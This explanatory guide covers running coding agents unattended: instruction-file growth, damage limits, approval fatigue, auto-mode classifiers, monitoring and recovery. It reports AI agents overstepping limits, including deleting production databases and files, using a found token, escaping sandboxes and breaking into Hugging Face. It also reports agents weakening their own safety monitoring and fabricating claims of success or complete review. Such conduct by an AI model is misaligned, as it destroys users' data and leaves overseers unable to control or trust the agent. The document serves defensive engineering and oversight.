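Many projects keep a file of standing instructions, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. When an agent makes a mistake, someone adds a line to prevent it next time, and few lines are ever deleted. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of the file at once. After a rewrite, the files grew back faster than before.

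Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing whether it still prevents a mistake. Testing can't easily settle this, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake, which then returns only when both are removed. Checking every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion tests. If people record why they added each instruction, the maintainer only has to check whether that reason still applies.

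The histories fit this explanation. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people were deleting instructions as they went out of date, older ones should have been deleted more often. But only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason, so the histories can't show much about the effect of recording reasons.

Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment in which one model maintained a list of instructions for another. The second model had to meet hidden requirements, and the maintainer learned about these requirements only through reports of failures. In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it and whether the instruction had worked. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model doing the tasks never saw them. After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211.3%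 longer than the reference list, and those with comments were 1.4% longer.

Both versions met about 44% of the requirements, while the reference list met 86%. So the comments kept the lists short but didn't make the instructions more effective. In a shorter test, maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks also kept their lists short, but their success rate was about five points lower than with the right comments, presumably because they deleted instructions that were still needed.

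Using a stronger model as the maintainer made the growth worse. Without comments, the excess length rose from 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 572% with Claude Opus 5, so better models may not solve this problem on their own.

There is much less evidence from real projects. In 11 cases, a model reconstructed the reasons behind existing instructions from the project's history and used them to prune the file. Agents then met 44.2% of the requirements, only slightly more than the 42.1% they met with the original file, but clearly more than the 37.6% they met after pruning without those reasons.

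### Keeping redundant comments out

A comment policy for an unattended run can be short enough to fit in the brief or the project's instruction file:

> Comment only to give a reason the code cannot show, such as an outside constraint or an alternative that failed. Describe changes in the commit message, not in the file. When you change code, correct or delete any comment that describes it. Keep working notes in "notes.md".

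A commit message is the note saved in the version history with each set of changes. The agent can use the separate notes file to work through a problem without leaving its reasoning in the code.

The harness can then check the comments, but only in lines the run added. If it also checks older lines, the agent may start tidying files unrelated to the job. A comment containing "updated", "previously" or "now" often records a change, and one that mostly repeats the words in the next line of code probably just restates it. A share of comments far above the project's usual level is another reason to look more closely. These rules will sometimes be wrong. For example, "The bank now rejects payments without a reference" contains "now" but gives a useful reason. The check should therefore flag comments for the clean-up pass rather than delete them.

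Some bad comments are useful warnings. During the Bun port, long comments justifying workarounds alerted Sumner to a problem in the code. Deleting the comments would have removed the warning and left the workarounds in place. Any comment that justifies a shortcut should go into the morning report before anyone deletes it.

Clean-up works best as a separate pass, after the tests succeed and before another session continues the work. A fresh session does the clean-up, using the changes and the comment policy. It may delete or shorten comments but not change the code. The harness can enforce this by stripping the comments from copies of the code from before and after the pass, then checking that the remaining code is identical. It should also rerun the tests and style checks, because some comments control other tools, such as by turning off a warning. Reading a 20,000-line change once costs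 $1.20 at 12 tokens a line and $5 per million tokens, so even a pass that reads it several times is cheap.

Duplicated code needs a separate job with its own brief, because merging two similar blocks can change how the program behaves. The merged code should go through the full test suite and reach the reviewer as its own pull request. Instructions given at the start mostly failed to slow the growth of redundant code, so a regular clean-up job will probably work better than a longer list of prohibitions.

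Before adopting a comment policy, the team should check that it doesn't lower the agent's success rate. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing a model's success with and without comments, and the team can test any policy the same way by running its usual test tasks with and without it. If the agent normally succeeds 82% of the time, about 150 runs under each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point drop, roughly the worst that Pan and colleagues found. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,000 runs under each condition. A small team can therefore rule out only large drops, which is another reason to prefer removing redundant comments afterwards to restricting comments while the agent writes.

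Whoever adds a line to the instruction file should record the failure that prompted it. In Chakrabarti's experiment, the model doing the tasks never saw these reasons, so the team should either keep them in a separate file or have the harness strip them before loading the instructions. An agent can use the reasons to propose deletions, but Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in the decision and exempting safety-related instructions from automatic pruning.

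## Limiting the damage a run can do

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Founder Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
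2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one delete request with this token, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, meaning the data customers were using, and its backups were on the same volume.

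The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms Crane's account of the token, the single request and the immediate deletion. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of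 AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation from April 27. Early reports that the last three months of data were permanently lost, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, are therefore out of date.

Much of the coverage centred on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of the cause. A model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the rules, the deletion and an angry customer, so it might have produced much the same admission whatever the cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution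 about details that come from the chatbot. The log of tool calls is better evidence because it can show whether the agent checked which environment the volume belonged to.

Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a deletion, understand it and intervene. Someone reading every step might have become suspicious earlier, when the agent started looking for a token. In an unattended run, any safeguard against the call has to be in place before the run starts.

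### Two later deletions

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma needs a scratch database for this comparison and empties it first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it was to blame for destroying the database.

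In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The work included rebuilding a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer counted 48,218 files deleted in 103 seconds.

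| | PocketOS, April | Personal website, July | Options software, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's mistake | Apparently took a live volume for a test one | Named the live database as a disposable one | Took links for ordinary folders |
| How it reached live data | A token it found | A connection the developer had set up | Ordinary access to files |
| Recovery | Apparently complete, after three days | Partial, from backups and other sources | Version history lost |
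| Evidence | Accounts from both companies | One Reddit post | One Reddit post, since deleted |

In all three cases, an agent doing test or maintenance work had access to live data, misjudged what a command would affect, and deleted live data that nobody had asked it to delete. Nothing blocked the deletion. Because each command was valid, these were silent errors of the most damaging kind.

The differences between these cases matter more than the similarities when choosing protections. Only the PocketOS agent went looking for access that nobody had given it. The July deletion was a side effect of a command that sounds like a harmless comparison, so a filter that looks for words like "delete" would probably have missed it. The September deletion required neither a password nor a network connection. Three cases that made the news can't show how often such incidents happen.

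### Limits, from strongest to weakest

The strongest limits make the damage impossible. Delayed deletion and separate backups make it reversible, and caps only restrict its size.

| Limit | Would it have prevented lasting loss in April? | In July? | In September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials for production | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolated workspace | Yes, if the token was outside it | No, because the agent had a direct connection | Yes |
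| List of permitted addresses | Only if it left out Railway | Only if it left out the live database | No |
| Delayed deletion by the host | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Backups stored apart | Yes, and they probably did | Partly, as they did | Yes, for everything already copied |
| Caps on money, time, disk space and calls | No | No | Only with a cap on deleted files |

An agent's **credentials** limit what it can delete, however badly it misunderstands the task. In July, the reset would have failed with an error if the agent had had read-only access to the live database. A token can be limited by place, such as a single project, and by operation, such as changing domains but not deleting storage. The narrower Railway tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited by place. If Crane is right that they had no limits by operation, even a narrower token for managing live domains might have been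 able to delete the live volume. Where a service doesn't offer limits by operation, the safest choice is to keep the token off any machine the agent uses.

An agent that can't log in may search the workspace for stored passwords and tokens, so it is worth searching for them before a run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other tokens. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. A separate identity also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from its owner's afterwards.

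An **isolated workspace**, or sandbox, is a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and little else. In September, the links would have led nowhere because the live files would have been outside the sandbox. In April, a sandbox would have helped only if the file with the token had not been copied with the project. Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured and that anything that needs access to the network or the host machine weakens the isolation.

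A sandbox can also have holes, and agents differ in how readily they use them. Anthropic tested this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

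| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The test combined a weak barrier with tasks that rewarded getting past it, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent would leave a well-built sandbox during ordinary work. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to make the choice of model a safety decision. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even 3.1% is more than 50 scenarios, so the sandbox shouldn't contain, or sit next to, anything the agent must not use.

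A **list of permitted network addresses** limits the workspace to the connections the job needs. Among other things, this stops an agent from sending data to the wrong place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. An address list would have blocked this, unless the job also needed that site.

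The list is less useful when test and live systems share an address. If the PocketOS job needed Railway's interface for staging, the same permitted address would also have accepted the request to delete live data. The NCSC therefore also mentions service-aware proxies, which can inspect the request as well as its destination. Such a proxy could, for example, allow reads and refuse deletions. Whatever enforces the list should run outside the agent's workspace. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that in July, agents built on OpenAI models got online during a security evaluation in which they were supposed to have no internet access, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

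**Delayed deletion** hides data immediately but keeps it for a set time before erasing it. When the PocketOS agent made its request, Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. It has since added the same delay to the API. The delay must be longer than the time until someone checks the run. If a run starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and the developer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and a 48-hour window may have closed. The agent must also be unable to erase the data permanently before the delay ends. A host's delay wouldn't normally cover files that a command deletes from a local disk, or the July case, where the database remained but its contents were deleted.

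**Backups stored apart** from the original limit the loss after a deletion to whatever changed since the last copy. They need to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. Crane objected that a copy on the same volume as the original isn't really a backup, and the same is true of a version history that exists only on the developer's computer. A remote copy of the repository would have saved the September project's history. Restoring can still take time, and PocketOS's customers spent days working without their recent records. A checkpoint can return the agent's own run to an earlier state, but it won't restore an outside database.

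**Caps** on spending, time, disk space and calls are the weakest protection against deletion, because a deletion can take only one call. They are meant for slower problems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May by six cyber agencies, describes agents that keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the growing number of tool calls strains the whole system. A cap on calls would stop that, and a cap on disk space keeps a run from filling the disk and crashing other programs on the same machine.

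The harness should cap time and calls, but the model provider should enforce the spending limit, because someone who steals the agent's key can use it outside the harness. After the coding service OpenCode exposed some users' keys in October, users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24's summary of an article sponsored by a security company.

A cap on deletions would have helped in September. At the reported speed of about 470 files a second, a limit of 100 files would have stopped the agent in less than a quarter of a second. The workspace would have to enforce the cap, since the harness receives only the command and can't count the files a script deletes.

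### Why a rule in the prompt is not a limit

PocketOS did have rules. In its reply to Crane, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane says this matches both Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. He concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

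A rule in the prompt influences which call the model makes next, but nothing then checks the call against the rule. If the agent's token lacks delete permission, the service refuses any delete request, regardless of the model's reasoning.

Rules also have gaps in their wording. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command, so the PocketOS agent went against the purpose of the quoted rule but arguably not its wording. In July, a rule against deleting live data wouldn't have helped if the agent didn't realise that the comparison would empty the database. A rule can also fail because of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The model may follow those instructions instead of the rule.

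Rules are still worth writing because they make mistakes less frequent. In Li's experiment, asking agents to perform every action exactly once nearly halved the duplicates in cases that a check could settle. That reduction is useful for duplicate emails, but it isn't enough as the only protection for a customer database.

Some features that vendors describe as limits may be weaker than they sound. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. A team can test a limit before relying on it by asking the agent, in a disposable copy, to do what the limit forbids.

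### Why people approve almost everything

Another way to control risky actions is to make the agent ask first. But Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 figures. Most requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. But people get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because each request interrupts the work, the right answer is nearly always yes, and they usually notice no difference when they stop reading.

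Anthropic commissioned an experiment that measured the effect more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own database may do better. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with its own classifier.

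A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off permission prompts for shell commands.

People pay more attention when a request is rare and raises a real choice. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. For an unattended run, this suggests asking a person to approve only the plan beforehand and any step that touches production afterwards. A request during the run, at 3 a.m. for example, would just hold up the work until morning.

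### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action should go ahead. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used it by default. According to Anthropic's description of the original design, each tool call goes through up to four stages:

1. Reading and searching files is always allowed, as are edits inside the project folder, because version control can undo them.
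2. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate check scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

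After the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if there is no user interface. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a run would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 harmless calls, so false alarms alone could end a very long job.

The classifier's misses are more serious. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place. In the later experiment with the 1,053 testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the 17% figure is probably more relevant to an overnight run.

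In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Vague briefs therefore make both the agent and the classifier less reliable.

The classifier doesn't receive the results of calls, so it may also lack the facts needed to detect an honest mistake. It would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS agent, because its rules forbid searching for unassigned credentials. The September deletion command may have looked like routine work on a test folder, with nothing to show that some of the folders were links. The classifier could have recognized the July command as dangerous only if it had information on both what Prisma does with a scratch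 database and which address belonged to the live database.

Even so, the classifier clearly beat the testers. It blocked 800 commands they approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

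Auto mode has improved since the first tests. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of that protection came from the models, since on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off.

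Anthropic doesn't present the classifier as a replacement for the other limits. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, and in August the company still advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### What official bodies advise, and what is binding

The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, giving them only the access the task requires, and never granting broad or unrestricted access. A passage quoted by TinyFish advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

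In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended keeping a person involved to review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. Taken literally, this rules out unattended runs, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers suggests that approving every action would add little safety. The NCSC's interim advice from the same month is easier to apply. The NCSC asks for human oversight of higher-risk activity, with named people responsible, live monitoring and the ability to halt the agent immediately, and warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software. A run can reasonably count as lower-risk if it works on a copy of the project without production credentials, but not if it has a live database password.

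On October 16, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency followed with ten practices for incidents in which an agent undermines human control by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, notes that the practices are voluntary. Lebanon24 reports that they mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. But some of the advice suits any overnight run, such as keeping logs that the agent can't alter and recording the actions it attempted but wasn't allowed to take.

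None of this guidance is legally binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human-oversight requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. An agent that repairs a web shop's invoice code wouldn't normally be one. Data-protection law is more likely to matter. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach. The company responsible has to report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. After an unattended run, the company may not become aware of a breach until someone looks at the results.

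## Watching a run, stopping it and recovering

An agent can stay within its access limits and still work on the wrong problem all night. A monitor has to detect this early enough in the run to save some of that time.

### Evidence that agents ignore

Judging by the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, it may help to look for evidence the agent already has but isn't using. Of those runs, 68 contained evidence of the error. No agent mentioned that evidence in 41 of them, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The agent that wrote to the wrong colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply also had signs of its mistake in two earlier results.

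In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form.

A small probability model in the paper shows how much repair matters. In the model, each step of a healthy run has a 3% chance of introducing an error. Once an error is present, each step has a 5% chance of making it permanent and some chance of repairing it. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are free of errors if the agent never repairs them, compared with about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of repairing an error. The rates are invented, but they show why an alarm does little good unless it leads to a repair.

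The runs that Wang and colleagues studied mostly involved teams of agents answering research questions. The coding-agent runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated are better evidence about software work, and two people reviewed the labels of every failed run. Errors occurred early in both studies, but the coding agents responded in time to at least one sign of error in 37% of failed runs, while the agents in Wang's study acted on the evidence in only seven of 68. The two studies define evidence differently, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* offers a plausible reason for the gap. It found that software agents often overlook their own mistakes and recover anyway, because test results and error messages correct them.

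There is usually little time to rescue a failing attempt. In half of the failed coding runs, at most one step separated the decisive error from the point after which the agent never recovered. The gap was longer than ten steps in only a fifth of them. A person or a fresh session might still have saved some of these runs, since the labels record only whether the agent recovered on its own. Even so, a monitor that waits for visible symptoms will rarely save the current attempt. It can still prevent hours of wasted work, because only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery.

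### Signals and thresholds for an eight-hour run

Suppose an agent has to upgrade a library in 200 of the web shop's files between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The budget for model fees is $160, which works out to $20 an hour, or 80 cents a file. Each step takes 20 seconds, so the agent can take up to 1,440 steps. The harness saves a checkpoint whenever a batch of files passes its tests, about every half hour.

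| Signal | Threshold | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls with the same result | Three in a row | Refuse the fourth and ask for another approach |
| No new file read and no change in files, tests or task list | 30 steps, or 10 minutes | Set the current file aside and start the next |
| No fall in the number of failing tests | 45 minutes | Return to the last checkpoint with a fresh session |
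| Fees per finished file | Twice the plan, after the first hour | Finish the current file, then pause until morning |
| A changed file outside the scope of the brief | One file | Restore the file; pause the run if it happens again |
| A claim of success without a matching test result | One claim | Run the tests and return the real result; end the session after a second such claim |

If the agent gets stuck at 11 p.m. and nobody is watching, it can waste seven hours and $140. The 45-minute rule cuts the cost to $15.

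The timer for failing tests should restart only when the number of failures reaches a new low. Otherwise, an agent that fixes one test by breaking another, and then reverses the change, would appear to be making progress all night. Some upgrades don't build until the last edit, so the task list is a better measure of progress for those.

The harness has to compare the files themselves after each command to find edits outside the scope, because a script can change files that the agent never named. A test result "matches" a claim of success if it comes from the current version of the code and at least one test ran. The timing of false claims justifies ending the session after a second one. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered.

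The harness should also record why each run ended. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a call. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

The numbers in the table are starting points, and a team should replace them with figures from its own successful runs. For example, it can find the longest stretch without progress in each of 20 good runs and set the threshold just above the longest of those. If the next good run resembles the others, it has about a 5% chance (1 in 21) of exceeding that threshold. With five signals set this way, up to 24% of good runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Most actions in the table are therefore mild, and only repeated or serious signals stop the work.

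### Fixed rules, a second model or a person

**Fixed rules** take little time to run and produce the same result every time. Crosley (2026), in *What Actually Breaks When You Run AI Agents Unsupervised*, describes checks that run automatically around Claude Code's tool calls and add about 0.2 seconds to each. Across more than 500 sessions, he classified 12% of the failures that needed his intervention as cases where the agent claimed that tests had passed but had never run them. The figure is based on one developer's own classification, published on his personal blog, so it shows that the problem occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

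Wang and colleagues judged that a rule against stalling would have applied to 40% of their failed runs. Rules miss errors that look like normal work, such as a wrong edit in a permitted file. None of these sources measured how often such rules raise false alarms.

**A second model** can read the log and compare it with the brief. Wang and colleagues judged in hindsight that an independent model reading the unused evidence would have caught 74% of the failures they studied. The one live test was much less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, half of them successful, and asked whether each run was already past recovery. When it flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. The requirements helped most where an agent had ignored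 one, raising the share found from 3% to 22%, so a monitor needs the brief as well as the log.

False alarms were rare, at 2–3% for the early parts of successful runs, but they add up when a monitor checks repeatedly. At 2.5% per check, a healthy eight-hour run checked every half hour would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. Checks of the same run are probably correlated, so the real chance is likely lower.

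The question a monitor is given also seems to matter, and "Can this run still succeed?" is more useful than "Has the agent made a mistake?" *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to find the first mistake in complete coding runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Two older models did so in only three or four, but they found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs. Some of the mistakes reported in successful runs may have been real ones that the agent later repaired, but they would still be a poor reason to stop a run.

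Specialised training may help models find mistakes in a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the best of six general models located the first mistake in 27% of software runs, and a small model trained on labelled runs did better. Using the small model to choose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task raised the success rate from 82% to 90%.

A monitor also has to be fast enough to intervene during the run. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviewed sessions after they had ended, which is useful for learning but too late to save the night's work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later monitor that can pause the session and alert the user. It follows the whole trajectory because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each one looks harmless. OpenAI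 reports that in a small replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI gives no rates, and it had to tune the first version to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

**A person called by an alert** can make decisions that neither rules nor models should make, such as whether to take the shop offline. But in a controlled study cited by Wang and colleagues, 36 participants overseeing a coding agent were confident in the result while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. An alert should therefore show how the agent's report conflicts with the evidence, for example: "The agent reports that all tests pass. The last test run had 14 failures."

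An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Each alert needs a named recipient and a default action if that person doesn't answer. For an overnight run, the default action should be to pause the run.

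These three forms of monitoring work best together. The rules can run after every tool call, while the second model reads the log at each checkpoint and whenever a rule fires. A person then gets a phone call only when the decision can't wait until morning.

### Keeping the watcher independent

A watcher that reads only the agent's summary will repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent mistakenly believes the live code is in "legacy", it will report that it successfully repaired the live code. Agents also overstate what they have checked. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

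One of Crosley's own checks has this weakness. It searches the agent's report for text such as "14 passed", which an agent can write without running any tests. His set-up also includes the proper remedy, a separate program that reruns the tests.

The agent's reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, which has good reason to look closer if the agent writes that it is about to work around a restriction. But the monitor should give no weight to the agent's assurance that everything is fine until the files, test results or service records confirm it.

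The monitor also has to be beyond the agent's control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports on OpenAI's October disclosure that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. An agent can't switch off a monitor it can't access, so the harness should send each call and result to a separate account where the agent can't change or delete them. The monitor's settings, thresholds and list of alert recipients should be kept there too, even if the agent's job is to tidy up the project's configuration.

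If the log stops arriving, the harness should pause the run, because a monitor with no log to check raises no alerts, just as it would if the run had no problems. Any agents or programs that the run starts need the same monitoring.

### Choosing how to recover

The right response depends on what has already changed and on whether the plan is still sound:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The call failed before it changed anything | Retry after a short wait |
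| Nobody knows whether the call took effect | Look up the result, and retry only if nothing happened |
| The files are damaged but the plan is sound | Return to a checkpoint |
| The plan itself is wrong | Return to a checkpoint and make a new plan |
| The agent has changed something outside its workspace | Undo that change separately |
| The outcome remains unknown, or undoing it could do more harm | Stop and leave the decision to a person |

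Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how much the timing of a fault matters. They ran workflows such as a database change or a software release twice, once normally and once with a single fault. They then counted how often the agent recovered, considering only cases in which it had succeeded without the fault. The following results are for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on the four workflows where a fault could strike at all three points:

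| When the fault strikes | Retry immediately | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

An immediate retry works as well as a more careful method if nothing has changed yet, but checking before retrying makes a large difference once a change is complete.

A half-finished change is the hardest to repair. All of the successes in the 26% came from one workflow, a software release in the cloud. The check found that the new version was already running, so the recovery procedure directed traffic to it without installing it again. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file, which Git uses to keep two programs from changing the same data at once. Every later attempt failed because the procedure had no step for removing the file. A recovery plan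 should therefore specify what to inspect and which repairs the agent or harness may make.

Blind retries are unsafe even with a more capable model. Across all 12 test workflows, when the retry rule simply repeated failed calls, the two commercial models recovered from only 21% of faults that struck after a change had already been made. Two much smaller Llama models recovered from 43% under the same rule. With request identifiers on every service, the commercial models recovered from 97%. The services were simulated and each run had only one fault, so recovery could be harder in a real overnight run.

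### Why a restored run can repeat its mistakes

A checkpoint restores the agent's state from when the harness saved it, including any mistaken assumptions. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough to recover 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so a restored run would have repeated it.

Suppose the invoice agent wrongly decides at 1 a.m. that the live code is in the "legacy" folder and writes this into its plan. The harness saves a checkpoint at 1:30, and a test of the running shop fails at 2:00. Restoring the checkpoint removes the edits made since 1:30, but the plan still names the wrong folder, so the agent makes much the same edits again.

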